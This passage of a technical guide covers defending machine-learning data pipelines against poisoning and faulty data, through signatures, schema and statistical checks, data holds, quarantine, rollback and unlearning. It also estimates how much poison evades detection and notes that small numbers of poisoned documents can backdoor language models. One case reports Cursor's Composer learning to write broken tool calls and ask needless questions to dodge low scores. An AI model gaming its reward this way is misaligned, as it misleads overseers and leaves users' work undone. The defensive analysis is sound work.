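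A digital signature closes this gap. The sender computes it from the record with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the record hasn't changed since. The signature stays with the record in storage, so the training job can verify it again just before training.

The May 2025 guidance from the NSA and its partners applies this to whole datasets. It recommends that the owner sign the original data, that anyone who revises the data sign the revision, and that the organisation store both in a signed, append-only ledger. Before each training run, the job should verify the ledger's certificate. If verification fails, the team should stop the run and audit the whole database. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* addresses this advice to US federal agencies, defence firms and operators of critical infrastructure, and encourages but doesn't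 require them to adopt it.

The guidance recommends signatures that future quantum computers couldn't forge, which is easier to do with files than with streams. In ML-DSA, the main US standard of this kind, a signature takes up at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519, a widely used older type. If each record is signed, a stream of 10,000 records a second would carry at least 24.2 MB of ML-DSA signatures every second, compared with 0.64 MB for Ed25519.

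| What the sender signs | Ed25519 | ML-DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Every record | 55 GB a day | 2.1 TB a day |
| One list of hashes a minute | 92 KB a day | 3.5 MB a day |
| One list of hashes a day | 64 bytes a day | 2.4 KB a day |

Signing in groups has two drawbacks. The pipeline can't verify a record until its minute is over. And if the gateway signs on behalf of thousands of shops, the signature shows only that the gateway sent the record, so whoever controls the gateway could invent sales for any shop.

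For a periodic import, the supplier can sign one list of files and their hashes, as The Update Framework does. The recipient can use this list to detect altered files, and also missing or extra files, which separate signatures on each file would not reveal.

Once a step changes a record, the original signature can't verify the result. When the join combines a payment with a fraud report, neither sender has signed the resulting labelled example. The join should verify both signatures, sign the example with its own key and store the identifiers of the two originals, so that anyone who later doubts the example can trace it to its sources.

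### Why a valid signature doesn't make data true

A signature proves that someone with the key produced exactly these bytes, but not that the bytes describe a real event. A merchant's terminal can sign a sale that never took place, and a cardholder with a valid login can dispute a genuine payment. Weckert's 99 phones could have signed every reading. A supplier that copied a false entry from a public directory will sign it along with the rest of its data.

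The NSA guidance makes the same point about content credentials, signed notes that record where an image or video came from and who edited it. They help someone judge whether the content is authentic but can't establish that it's true.

For data from the open web, the guidance suggests checking whether sources agree. A developer might trust a caption only if many websites give the same image that caption, so that an attacker has to change many sites instead of one. The method works only if the sites are independent, but one person can own 50 websites, and many honest sites copy their captions from the same place. The method also discards true information that appears only once.

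Verified identities do let a pipeline limit how many examples one merchant contributes to a training run, and they let the team find everything a merchant sent if that merchant turns out to be dishonest. But an attacker can get around the limit by opening more accounts, as with votes on chatbot answers, so the limit is only as effective as the process for issuing identities.

### Checking the form of each record

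A schema lists the fields that a record must have and the values that each may take. A short one for payments might look like this.

| Field | Rule | What it would reject |
|---|---|---|
| Card | Required | A payment without a card |
| Amount | 0.01 to 100,000 euros | −5.00 |
| Event time | At most one minute ahead of the clock | A payment at 12:00 stamped 18:00 |
| Merchant | Listed in the directory | An unknown shop |
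| Transaction number | New for this terminal | A second copy |

The first three rules need only the record itself, so a stream can apply them before storing anything. The last two depend on the transaction numbers already received and a current merchant directory. If the directory arrives once a night, a streaming check will treat every shop that opened today as fake. A nightly import can load the directory before the payments, so it makes this mistake less often.

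Accepted ranges have to be wide enough for unusual but genuine values, so they let many errors through. Suppose the upper limit for a payment is 100,000 and a source switches from euros to cents. A payment of 40 euros arrives as 4,000 and passes, and only payments above 1,000 euros exceed the limit. Stating the unit in each record helps if the sender updates it. Otherwise, the team has to notice that the typical amount has risen a hundredfold, which takes many records.

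Huang and colleagues list three places to validate data: at the source, during ingestion and at the destination. A check at the source alerts an honest sender to a bug fastest, but an attacker can skip it. The team running the pipeline therefore has to repeat every important check on machines it controls. A standard Kafka broker doesn't look inside the records it stores, so a separate program has to check them, either before they reach the broker or between the broker and the training store.

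That program must be able to inspect a harmful record without crashing. In October 2026, Apache Kafka announced a flaw in its broker. A compressed message of about 90 bytes could have a declared record size of 2 gigabytes, and the broker would try to reserve that much memory before checking the declared size against the actual data. Any sender with write permission could crash the broker this way. The new versions limit the declared size, but the limit is practically infinite until the operator lowers it.

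Another flaw from the same month affected Kafka Streams, a library for programs that process Kafka data. A single record with a timestamp near the maximum value could make such a program loop forever. Restarting didn't help, because the program read the same record again. Since version 4.0, brokers have rejected such timestamps by default, so this earlier range check protected programs that had the bug.

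### Rules that a tool infers

Writing rules by hand takes too long when a feed has hundreds of columns, so several tools infer them from past data. In *Auto-Validate*, Song and He (2021) tested two of these tools on text columns from Microsoft's pipelines. Google's tool raised false alarms on more than 90% of the columns and Amazon's on more than 20%. For example, when a column contained only dates from March 2019, Google's tool listed those dates as the permitted values, so it would have rejected 1 April. Google tells developers in the tool's documentation to review the rules before using them.

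Auto-Validate infers a pattern instead of a list. For the dates, the pattern would be three letters, two digits and four digits. To decide how general the pattern should be, Auto-Validate searches the company's other tables for similar columns and picks a pattern that would rarely have caused false alarms on them.

Song and He gave Auto-Validate the first tenth of each of 1,000 columns and tested its rules on the rest. No pattern tool could handle 429 of the columns, many of which contained ordinary language such as company names. On the other 571, 96% of the rules raised no false alarm. To measure what the rules would catch, the researchers replaced each column with the other columns in turn, and the rules flagged 88% of these swaps. If the 429 columns count as failures, the share flagged falls to about half.

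Swapping whole columns imitates a common accident in which a source adds or removes a field and shifts every later field by one position. An attacker can easily pass a check designed to catch this, because a forged merchant number with the right number of digits still fits the expected pattern.

### Who may change the schema

Someone who can edit the schema can switch off a check without sending any data, just by adding one value to a list or one zero to a limit. The people who send the data should be able to propose schema changes but not approve them, and the pipeline should keep every old version and record who approved each change.

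Inferred rules need the same control. If a tool learns new rules from each night's import and applies them automatically, an attacker can widen the limits a little every night, much as poisoned records can shift what an adaptive filter accepts.

Format changes are also harder to manage in a stream. Shops update their terminals at different times, so records in the old and new formats can arrive side by side for weeks. With a nightly import from one supplier, both sides can switch between one night and the next. Each record in a stream should include its format version, and the pipeline should accept only approved versions. The old version needs an end date, because an attacker may prefer it if its rules are looser.

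### How many records a test needs

Statistical checks can catch problems that no single record reveals, but only with enough records. Suppose a card processor receives 1,000 labelled payments a minute, of which 1% are fraudulent, and an attacker's false disputes raise the rate to 1.2%. Even without an attack, the rate varies from sample to sample. The usual size of this variation is the standard error:

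standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the normal rate and *n* is the number of records.

| Sample | Records | Standard error | Size of the rise in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | 1,000 | 0.31 points | 0.6 |
| 100 minutes | 100,000 | 0.031 points | 6.4 |
| One day | 1.44 million | 0.008 points | 24 |

A common rule raises an alarm when a value is more than three standard errors from normal. During the attack, about 2% of the one-minute samples would trigger the alarm. A sample of 100,000 would almost always do so.

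Short attacks, by contrast, are easier to detect in a one-minute sample than in a full day's data. If the attacker submits all the false disputes within one minute and raises that minute's rate to 5%, the rise is 12.7 standard errors in the one-minute sample. Over the whole day, the 40 extra frauds raise the rate by only 0.3 standard errors. A team that stores its stream can run both tests, but a team that receives one file a day needs exact times in the file to do so.

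Large samples also don't help when an attack affects only a small group. If a shop has 1,000 payments a day, its two extra frauds are too few to notice in the daily total. Even when the nightly import is checked for that shop alone, the difference is only 0.6 standard errors, the same as in the one-minute sample of all shops. The team can test each shop separately over a longer period, but more tests mean more false alarms.

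### How many false alarms to expect

A normally distributed value lies more than three standard errors from its mean 0.27% of the time. A test that flags such values can therefore raise many false alarms when a team runs it often on many features. With 200 features and one-minute windows, the pipeline makes 288,000 comparisons a day and raises about 780 false alarms. If it checks the same features in a daily batch, it makes 200 comparisons and raises a false alarm about once every two days.

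Raising the limit to five standard errors should cut the 780 false alarms to about one every six days, but a test then needs 2.8 times as many records to detect the same change. The formula also underestimates false alarms for rare events, because their counts are extreme more often than a normal distribution predicts. With ten frauds expected per minute, 26 or more will occur by chance about once in 64,000 minutes, about 55 times as often as the formula predicts. If all 200 features were counts like this one, the pipeline would still raise four or five false alarms a day. For counts, it's better to calculate the exact probability.

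A short history can also cause false alarms. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) gives a typical rule that compares today's value with the mean and standard deviation of the last seven days. Seven values give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and when the estimate is too low, ordinary days look extreme. If the values are normally distributed, a limit of three standard deviations based on seven days produces false alarms about 3% of the time instead of 0.27%, or about six a day across 200 features.

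Many features also change together, so one harmless event can set off a hundred alarms at once. Values normally shift on quiet nights and busy shopping days, so these tests, like the alarms for missing data, should compare each value with earlier values from the same hour or weekday. This matters most for one-minute windows, because a daily batch averages over day and night.

### Adding up evidence over time

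A stream doesn't have to judge each minute alone. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for factory inspection, keeps a running total of small excesses:

*S*<sub>t</sub> = max(0, *S*<sub>t−1</sub> + *x*<sub>t</sub> − *r*)

Here *x*<sub>t</sub> is the number of frauds in minute *t*, and *r* is a reference value between the normal count and the count the team wants to detect. The test raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a threshold.

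The card processor normally has 10 frauds a minute and wants to detect a rise to 12, so it sets *r* to 11. If the next four minutes bring 12, 9, 15 and 13 frauds, *S* goes to 1, back to 0, then to 4 and 6. In normal times *S* keeps falling back to zero because the average minute subtracts one, but during the attack it tends to rise because the average minute adds one.

The table compares a CUSUM that has a threshold of 36 to a test that raises an alarm after any single minute with 24 or more frauds. Each raises a false alarm about once a week. The times are approximate averages.

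| Fraud rate rises from 1% to | Single-minute test | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05% | 3 days | 13 hours |
| 1.1% | 39 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 1.2% | 12 hours | 34 minutes |
| 1.5% | 53 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 5% | 1 minute | 1–2 minutes |

CUSUM also works well with many features. If 200 features each caused one false alarm a week, the team would get 29 a day. Raising the threshold from 36 to about 64 cuts the total to one a week, and the average delay in detecting a rise to 1.2% grows only from 34 minutes to about an hour.

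But an online learner trains before the alarm goes off, and in 34 minutes it has processed 34,000 examples, including about 68 false fraud labels. A nightly check might not detect the attack for many hours, but if it runs before training, the bad data won't have affected the model. An attack that begins late in the day is an exception, because the daily test needs roughly 360 extra frauds to reach three standard errors, which takes three hours at two a minute. If the false disputes start at 23:00 and the import closes at 01:00, the test will probably miss them until the next night.

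The reference value, like the centre of a filter, has to stay fixed or change only after someone has reviewed the new value. The pipeline also has to keep *S* across restarts, or every crash will erase the evidence so far.

### What Meta found in production

Breck and colleagues at Google described one of the first large validation systems for machine learning data in a 2019 paper. The system compared each record with a schema of types and loose limits, and measured how far each feature's distribution had moved. The schema checks are now common. Shankar and colleagues report that engineers at both Google and Meta found that the distribution checks raised too many false alarms on datasets with many features.

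At Meta, engineers first asked for an alert whenever the share of filled-in values in a feature fell by more than 30%. So many of the alerts were false that the engineers silenced them and eventually gave up on the method. Blocking too many models is also a problem, because the old model stays in use and goes out of date.

Shankar and colleagues then built a system called GATE, which works on one day of data at a time:

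1. It calculates six statistics for every feature, such as the share of filled-in values, the mean and the number of distinct values.
2. It expresses each one as a distance from the average of the last seven days, in standard deviations.
3. It groups features that usually change together and averages the distances within each group.
4. It compares the resulting summary with those of earlier days and raises an alarm if even the most similar good days are unusually far away.

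Comparing each day's data with individual past days lets a Sunday match earlier Sundays. Averaging within groups of features prevents one event from setting off many alarms and helps engineers find the cause. In one case, a model with more than 10,000 features had been performing poorly for days. Most features had at least one odd statistic, but the oddest group was mostly audio features, which pointed to an audio bug.

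The researchers tested GATE on two Instagram datasets, each covering about a month and at least 20,000 features. A day counted as bad if the model's predictions became clearly worse or users' clicks fell sharply. They set each method to catch 90% of the bad days and measured its precision, the share of alarms that were right. The best of their methods, usually GATE, had 2.9 times the precision of an earlier method on the first dataset and 1.3 times on the second.

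These factors are based on few events. Under the strictest definition, 17% of the days in the first dataset were bad, which is about five days. The second dataset had bad days almost half the time, so even alarms raised at random would often have been right. As far as the paper describes them, none of the failures was an attack. GATE's averaging could help an attacker, because if one of ten features in a group moves by ten standard deviations and the others stay normal, the group's average distance rises only from about 0.8 to 1.7.

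The paper's most useful warning is that testing the finished model can miss corrupted data. Before release, a retraining job usually tests the new model on a small part of the newest data, held out from training. If a bug has corrupted that day's data, it has probably corrupted the test set in the same way, so the bad model passes. Suppose an app update wrongly records every video as muted. The model learns to ignore sound and still passes, because the test videos are also recorded as muted. It then fails when engineers repair the app, because the live data no longer looks like its training data.

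Poisoned labels can also go undetected if the test set comes from the same source as the training data. Testing on an older set that someone has reviewed avoids this, but can penalise a model for learning a real change. Testing on both sets is safer, and a model that does well on the new data but badly on the old is worth investigating.

Newer work has added more advice than measurements. The catalogue by Huang and colleagues draws on 42 articles, of which 19 discuss data validation, but only eight discuss logins and permissions, and five discuss encryption. It doesn't measure how many errors or attacks these safeguards stop. The results from Meta and Microsoft therefore remain the better evidence, but both concern accidents in batches of data, not attacks on a stream.

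### Poison that passes every check

None of the checks in this section will reliably stop a careful attacker who uses valid accounts to send small numbers of correctly formed records with ordinary values. For the statistical checks, it is possible to quantify how much such an attacker can still do.

An attacker who controls 0.1% of the records can move any percentage calculated from the data, such as the fraud rate or the share of payments above 100 euros, by at most about 0.1 percentage points. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard way to compare two distributions, measures the largest difference between them in the share of records above any given value. Even if the attacker put every false record where it was easiest to detect, the test would need about 3.7 million records in each of two imports to detect this difference at the usual 5% significance level.

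Checks on larger imports can detect a smaller share of bad records, but they can also miss a larger number of them. The three-standard-error test on the card processor's fraud rate allows about nine extra frauds in a one-minute sample, 360 in a daily import and 1,100 in an import ten times as large. This number grows with the square root of the number of records. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs to backdoor a language model barely grows with the dataset, so the same attack is harder to detect in a larger dataset.

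Two pieces of advice in the NSA guidance are weak against such an attacker. One is to add clean data until it outnumbers the poison, which does little against a backdoor for the reason just given. The other is to treat slow changes as probable drift (natural change in the data) and sudden ones as probable attacks. But a source that switches from euros to cents causes a sudden change by accident, and an attacker who knows the rule can make changes gradually. The guidance itself warns that reviewers may miss subtle edits that look valid to people but affect what a model learns.

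In the card example, the attackers might be ten customers who each dispute one genuine payment a month at the same shop. Their logins are valid, every field is correct, and ten disputes among millions of payments don't change any statistic that anyone monitors. Evidence against them appears only weeks after the disputes arrive, when the shop produces signed receipts or the bank notices that the same ten people keep complaining.

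## Holding, releasing and rolling back data

A bank might need weeks to discover that ten customers have been disputing genuine payments. A model that trains on each dispute as soon as it arrives will have learned from all of them by then, but if the bank waits before using disputes for training, it can still remove some of them. How much the wait helps depends on the detection time, which is how long it takes to discover bad data after it arrives.

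### How much poison enters training

Suppose an attacker sends 1,000 poisoned records an hour. After six hours, the team discovers the attack, blocks the sender and removes all the poison that no model has used yet. The table shows how many poisoned records have entered training by then.

| Design | Average wait before training | Attack starts at a random time | Attacker knows the schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
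| Stream, immediate training | None | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Hourly batches | 30 min | 5,500 | Almost 6,000 |
| Daily import | 12 h | 750 | Almost 6,000 |
| Stream with a 3-hour hold | 3 h | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Stream with a hold just over 6 hours | 6 h | 0 | 0 |

With hourly batches, the last batch ran half an hour before the discovery on average, so about 500 records are still waiting. With a daily import, three in four attacks fall entirely between two imports and add no records. In the fourth, the import runs during the six hours and takes in 3,000 records on average, so the average across all attacks is 750. But if the attacker knows that the import runs at 01:00 and starts the attack just after 19:00, almost all 6,000 records get in.

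For a stream, the number is

poisoned records used = rate × (detection time − hold time)

or zero if the hold is longer than the detection time. The schedule doesn't appear in this formula, so knowing it gives the attacker no advantage.

The daily import protects only because its records happen to wait. Some wait 24 hours and some only a minute, and an attacker can choose the minute. Even against an attacker who doesn't know the schedule, a fixed wait is at least as good on average as a varying one of the same average length:

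| Detection time | Stream with a 12-hour hold | Daily import (average wait 12 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 h | 0 | 750 |
| 18 h | 6,000 | 6,750 |
| 30 h | 18,000 | 18,000 |

A daily import can also hold back new records. If the job skips records less than six hours old, it also takes in none of the poison in the first example, but its records then wait 18 hours on average.

### What the calculation assumes

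The most important assumption is that someone finds the poison. If nobody ever does, a hold only postpones the damage.

For a hold to be useful, checks, corrections or complaints must also be able to reveal bad data while it waits. The evidence must come from the data itself or from an outside source, such as a shop's signed receipts. If the first sign of trouble is strange predictions from the model, the six hours to discovery begin only when the model starts to train on the poisoned data. A six-hour hold then moves the discovery from hour 6 to hour 12, and the model still takes in 6,000 records.

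The calculation assumes that the team finds every poisoned record. If it finds 90%, the other 600 enter training when their hold ends.

Real detection times also vary. If they follow an exponential distribution with a mean of six hours, a six-hour hold lets through about 2,200 records on average, a 12-hour hold about 800 and a 24-hour hold about 110. A hold equal to the average detection time therefore lets through more than a third of the records that would get through with no hold.

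Holding training data does not protect the prediction path, where a false payment count takes effect as soon as the model reads it.

### Choosing and running a hold

A team can list how long it took to detect each past incident and choose a hold long enough to have caught, say, nine in ten. The list leaves out incidents that nobody discovered, so it makes any hold look more effective than it is. The estimate that a one-day hold would catch 90% of reverted Wikipedia edits has the same weakness, because it leaves out bad edits that nobody reverted.

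The harm from holding data depends on how quickly the data loses its value. *Ekko* (Sima, Fu and colleagues, 2022) describes a 15-day test at the Chinese technology company Tencent, in which one copy of a model that ranks short videos trained on live data and another trained on data that was 20 minutes late. With live data, the share of recommended videos less than an hour old was 3.82% higher, and users spent 1.68% more time browsing. A platform like this would probably reject a six-hour hold, but the same hold would make little difference to a bank that already waits weeks for fraud reports.

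The length of the hold can vary by source. A pipeline could use data from a long-standing supplier after an hour and data from a new account after a week. An attacker can get around this by opening accounts early and behaving well at first, but that makes the attack slower and more expensive.

A stream needs no extra storage for a short hold, because the broker keeps the records anyway. The training job reads six hours behind the newest record, while the live inputs come from the same log without a delay. The job must measure the hold from the broker's arrival time rather than the event time, because the sender supplies the event time and an attacker could backdate a record by six hours to skip the hold.

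Removing a record during the hold is harder, because Kafka can't delete single records from the middle of an ordinary log. Instead, the team can keep a list of blocked senders and record identifiers for the job to check just before training.

### Quarantine

Records that fail a check should go into quarantine, a separate store where no model uses them and nobody deletes them until someone reviews them. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, recommends separating problem data so that a company can analyse errors, meet legal requirements and recover usable records.

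The pipeline should store each rejected record's original bytes, sender and arrival time, along with the name and version of the check that rejected it. If an outdated merchant directory makes a check reject payments to every shop that opened this week, the team can update the directory, rerun the check on the quarantined payments, and release those that pass. The released payments are old records by then, so they need the same restricted route into storage as a backfill.

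An attacker can also flood the quarantine with thousands of malformed records to hide a few that need scrutiny, or to tire reviewers until they approve everything in bulk. Sorting the quarantine by sender and by the reason each record was held lets a reviewer handle a flood from one sender with a single decision. Senders shouldn't be able to release their own records.

The team should also monitor which kinds of records the quarantine removes. If a check rejects most payments from one type of terminal, the model learns little about payments from those terminals, including fraudulent ones.

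### Writing, testing and publishing a batch

A batch can pass every check on its individual records and still be wrong as a whole. Many teams therefore write each batch to a version of the table that no training job reads, test it there and then publish it. Engineers call this write-audit-publish.

Apache Iceberg's *Branching and Tagging* gives the steps for Iceberg, an open-source format for large tables. Iceberg records every change to a table as a new snapshot, and a branch is a named pointer to a series of snapshots.

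1. Turn on the table's setting for staged writes.
2. Create an "audit" branch from the table's current snapshot, with an expiry of, say, seven days.
3. Write the new batch to that branch.
4. Test the branch.
5. If it passes, move the main table's pointer forward to the branch's newest snapshot.

None of the new records are visible to programs that read the main table until step 5, when they all appear at once. If the batch fails, the team leaves it unpublished and should copy any records it wants to investigate into quarantine before the branch expires. A team that wants a hold can delay publishing until the hold ends.

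The branch doesn't isolate schema changes, because all branches share the table's schema. If someone removes a column, it disappears from every branch at once. In Apache Iceberg's example, the write command names the main table, and only a separate setting diverts the data to the branch. A job that omits the setting could write straight to the main table. The job that loads data should therefore have permission to write only to the branch, and a different account should publish the data.

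### Testing the new model

Data that looks clean can still produce a bad model, so the model needs its own tests before release. AWS's *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats* recommends comparing each new model with earlier versions on the same test data and looking for specific areas where it has become worse. That test data should be a fixed, reviewed set that the pipeline can't change. Engineers at Meta can also add individual cases that a new model has to get right, according to Shankar and colleagues.

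A larger test set doesn't help if the test is biased. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) simulated this for AI agents that update themselves. When the test was strongly optimistic, a simple acceptance rule let harmful updates through in 2,997 of 3,000 runs with 5,000 test samples, and in the same number with 80,000. A test set drawn from poisoned data has this kind of error, which more data from the same source can't correct.

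After the fixed test, the team can give the new model a small share of live traffic. Suppose a bank sends it 1% of its 207,000 daily payments, or 2,070. If the old model blocks 1% of payments, the new one should block about 21 of these. If it blocks 41, something is clearly wrong, because the difference is about 4.5 standard errors. But if the bank has 100 fraudulent payments a day, the new model receives only about one, which may not be reported for weeks. A one-day trial can therefore show that a model blocks too many payments, but not that it misses fraud. It also won't reveal a backdoor unless someone uses the trigger during the trial.

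Tencent's system skips the offline test so that updates can go live in 2.4 seconds. Sima and colleagues describe a safeguard that checks the updates after they go live. The newest model serves almost everyone, while a "baseline" model several minutes behind serves less than 1% of traffic. If the newest model does clearly worse than the baseline, the system stops the updates and returns to an earlier state.

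That earlier state comes from what Tencent calls witness servers. They receive every update but keep recent ones in a separate log, and apply them to their stored copy only once the model has proved healthy. During a rollback, the servers send back only the parameters that differ, which is quick because only about 3% of parameters change in an average hour.

The baseline model is good at revealing sudden damage from noisy data, but it trains on the same stream as the live model. If it runs ten minutes behind, then after six hours of the attack in the first example it has trained on 5,833 poisoned records and the live model on 6,000, so the two would probably look much alike.

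### Limiting how far one update can go

A pipeline can also limit how much a model may change between reviews. In the running-mean example, 100 poisoned records raised the mean by 3 standard deviations. If the mean may move at most 0.1 standard deviations a day from the last approved value, the same shift takes at least 30 days, and a reviewer has to approve every step. A legitimate change of that size takes just as long, so the team needs a way to approve larger steps by hand.

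The limit should apply to a period of time. If it applies to each update instead, a model that updates hourly can move by 2.4 standard deviations a day.

The distance between a neural network's old and new weights is a poor measure of how differently the two models behave. It is more useful to limit how many decisions change on the fixed test set, for example by stopping any release that changes more than 1% of them, though this limit doesn't stop a backdoor either.

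*Intelligent Elastic Feature Fading* (2026) takes a similar approach to the inputs of ranking models. Engineers change an input gradually to avoid a sudden shift, and they can reverse the change without retraining the model.

### Cursor's discarded failures

Cursor, the coding tool, retrains its model Composer on users' interactions and can release a new version about every five hours. It described the method in March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that each cycle collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current model and turns users' responses into scores. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Cursor then tests the new model and releases it if it shows no significant decline.

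In a live comparison, users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

Composer also learned to write invalid "tool calls" on tasks where it was likely to fail. It has to write these calls in an exact format to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so they never received a bad score.

Suppose a proper attempt at a hard task succeeds one time in five, and that success scores +1 and failure −1. The average score is −0.6. A broken call is dropped from the training data and in effect scores 0, so it looks like a better choice than a proper attempt. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures, which lowers their score to −1 in this example.

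In a second case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the model was making fewer edits and changed the scoring.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to hide in live training than in a simulation, because real users notice when their work doesn't get done. This holds only if the users' reactions reach the training data. In the case of the broken calls, the filter removed the examples that would have shown the problem. Dropping incomplete records from a fraud pipeline can have the same effect if fraudulent payments are incomplete more often than genuine ones.

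A long hold would also be difficult for Cursor. Jackson and colleagues want the training data to come from the model version they are training, because older data makes training harder and makes the model more likely to overdo some behaviours. If Cursor held data for a day, the data would come from a model about five versions old. Cursor therefore has to rely mainly on tests before release and limits on how much one user can contribute.

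### Cloudflare's oversized feature file

A fault can also cause damage without changing the model. On 18 November 2025, many websites that use Cloudflare, a company that protects and delivers web traffic, began showing error pages. Cloudflare (2025) traced the failure to its bot detection system, in which a model estimates whether each request comes from a person or a program. The model needs a file listing its features, which a database query rebuilt every five minutes so the system could react quickly to new bots.

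That morning, Cloudflare changed the permissions on the database, and the query began to return duplicate rows. The file normally listed about 60 features. With the duplicates, it exceeded the limit of 200 built into the software that read it, and the software crashed.

Cloudflare was changing the permissions gradually, so the query produced a good or bad file depending on which part of the database it used. The network recovered and then failed again, which made engineers wrongly suspect an attack. The company's separately hosted status page also went down by coincidence.

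| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Cloudflare changes the permissions |
| 11:28 | Customers see the first errors |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects a problem |
| 13:37 | Engineers focus on restoring an older file |
| 14:24 | They stop the production of new files |
| 14:30 | The older file is in place, and most traffic flows again |

The failure lasted about three hours, although Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) later put it at about two hours and ten minutes. The alarm went off after three minutes, but engineers needed another two hours to identify the file as the cause. A team deciding how long to hold data should include time for this kind of investigation in its detection time, because it can't remove bad data until it knows which data is bad.

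Some customers were on an older version of the software, which gave every request a score of zero instead of crashing, so sites that blocked bots also blocked people. This failure is harder to notice than an error page and closer to what a poisoned input would do.

The file was an input to the model, not training data, so the model was undamaged. Restoring an old file was enough, whereas Cursor had to change its scoring and retrain its model.

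Counting the rows or testing the file on one machine would have revealed that it was too large. Cloudflare already released new software in stages, starting with its own employees, but sent configuration files to its whole network within seconds. By May 2026, it had begun releasing configuration files gradually too, and rolling them back automatically if errors increase. If a machine can't read a new file, it keeps the old one, an approach the company calls "fail stale".

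Staged release suits this system better than a hold of several hours, during which new bots would go unblocked. Keeping the old file is also risky, because an attacker who can spoil every new file can keep the list out of date. The team therefore needs an alarm that goes off when the file in use is too old.

### Going back to a clean model

When a team finds poison in its training data, it should first stop training and switch to a model from before the attack. Otherwise, the next scheduled run could start before the team fixes the data and learn from the same poison. Shankar and colleagues report that engineers at Meta often need longer to fix a data bug than the interval between retraining runs.

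To know which model is clean, the team needs to record which data each model was trained on. It can store the table's snapshot number with every model version, or the last Kafka offset from each log. If the first poisoned record is at offset 50,000, every model trained on that log up to that offset or beyond is suspect. So are any averages or other models built from the same records. Data collected while the poisoned model was live needs review too, since a payment that the model wrongly blocked will never get a label.

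A team can roll back a poisoned model only if it still has a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from before the attack. If it keeps daily checkpoints for a week and discovers an attack that began ten days ago, all of them are poisoned. Keeping weekly checkpoints for a few months and monthly ones for longer solves this at a modest cost. The stored data has to go back just as far.

Retention settings are worth checking carefully. Apache Iceberg's guide describes keeping a weekly snapshot for a month, but the command below that description keeps it for only seven days. A team that copied the command and needed to roll back three weeks later would no longer have the clean snapshot.

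*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends testing the rollback procedure and storing everything the old version needs alongside it. For example, an old fraud model might expect an input that the pipeline stopped producing last month. The people responsible also need access to their tools during a failure. In November 2025, Cloudflare's own security systems kept some engineers from the tools they needed, and in April 2026 more than 200 of its staff took part in a drill.

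### Retraining without the poison

The old model is clean but out of date, so the team has to retrain without the poisoned records. How much work this takes depends on how the team normally trains the model. The table compares an online learner that saves a checkpoint every day with a model that a nightly job trains from scratch on the last 30 days of data.

| | Online learner | Nightly training from scratch |
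|---|---|---|
| Data to process if the attack began 6 hours ago | 6 to 30 hours' worth | 30 days' worth |
| Data to process if poison is scattered over 30 days | 30 to 31 days' worth | 30 days' worth |
| What the team must have stored | A clean checkpoint and all later records, in order | The last 30 days of records |
| If nobody finds the poison | It may keep its influence indefinitely | It drops out after 30 days |

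For the nightly model, recovery is an ordinary training run with some records left out. The online learner has less to process after a recent attack, but it must also catch up with records that arrive in the meantime. If it can process data *s* times as fast as new data arrives, then

catch-up time = backlog / (*s* − 1)

At ten times the normal speed, clearing an 18-hour backlog takes two hours, and clearing a 30-day backlog takes more than three days. Adding machines helps less than it does for a batch job, because each training step starts from the result of the previous one.

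ByteDance's Monolith recommender makes daily backups and stores its training examples, which gives it most of what a rollback requires. Liu and colleagues found that losing a day's updates hardly mattered, but they were considering one failed machine in a thousand. A rollback after poisoning reverts the whole model at once, so their finding doesn't show how much performance the model would lose.

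*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) tested exact replay on language models. During training, the system logs which records went into each step, in what order, and with which learning rate and random seed. To remove records, it returns to the last checkpoint before any of them was used and repeats the training from there without their contribution. For a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the log took up 4.1 MB, compared with 11.1 GB for one checkpoint. After the system removed a random 5% of records, all the model's parameters exactly matched those of a separate run without those records.

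The replay took 3,136 seconds, almost as long as the 3,183 seconds of the original training. The table shows why, using results from a smaller model.

| Records removed | Share of training repeated |
|---|---|
| 1%, late in training | 41% |
| 1%, in the middle | 80% |
| 0.1%, at the start | 100% |
| 5%, at random | 100% |

If *m* bad records are scattered at random, removing them means repeating about *m*/(*m* + 1) of the training on average, even with a checkpoint before every step. That is half of the training for one record and 95% for 20. A burst of poison found quickly therefore takes little retraining to remove from an online learner, while a few false disputes a month take about as much as starting again. Exact replay also requires the same software and hardware, and a log kept from the start.

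An approach that takes less computation is to log every change to the weights and subtract those caused by bad records. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) describes this as impractical for large language models. Logging 100,000 updates to a model with one billion parameters, at two bytes each, would take up 200 TB. The subtraction also isn't exact, because later updates depend on earlier ones. In the running-mean example, only 37% of a record's effect is left after 100 more records, so subtracting the full original change would overcorrect. The paper instead uses the few checkpoints that developers normally keep, which removes the data's influence only approximately.

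### Poison that the team misses

Retraining works only if the team leaves out nearly all of the poisoned data. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) manipulated 1% of the training images, then retrained without the ones they treated as discovered. The harmful effects remained even when they left out 80% of the manipulated images, which leaves 100 in a set of 50,000. *Potion* (2024) likewise warns that poisoned data left in the training set restores the backdoor in the new model.

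Faster methods adjust the existing model, but most of them quickly become less effective when the team has found less than 80% of the bad data, according to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026). Goel and colleagues found one exception, which weakens the parts of the model most closely tied to the known poison. It removed a backdoor when only 10% of the poison had been identified, but it lowered the model's overall accuracy and failed completely when the attack had swapped the labels of two classes.

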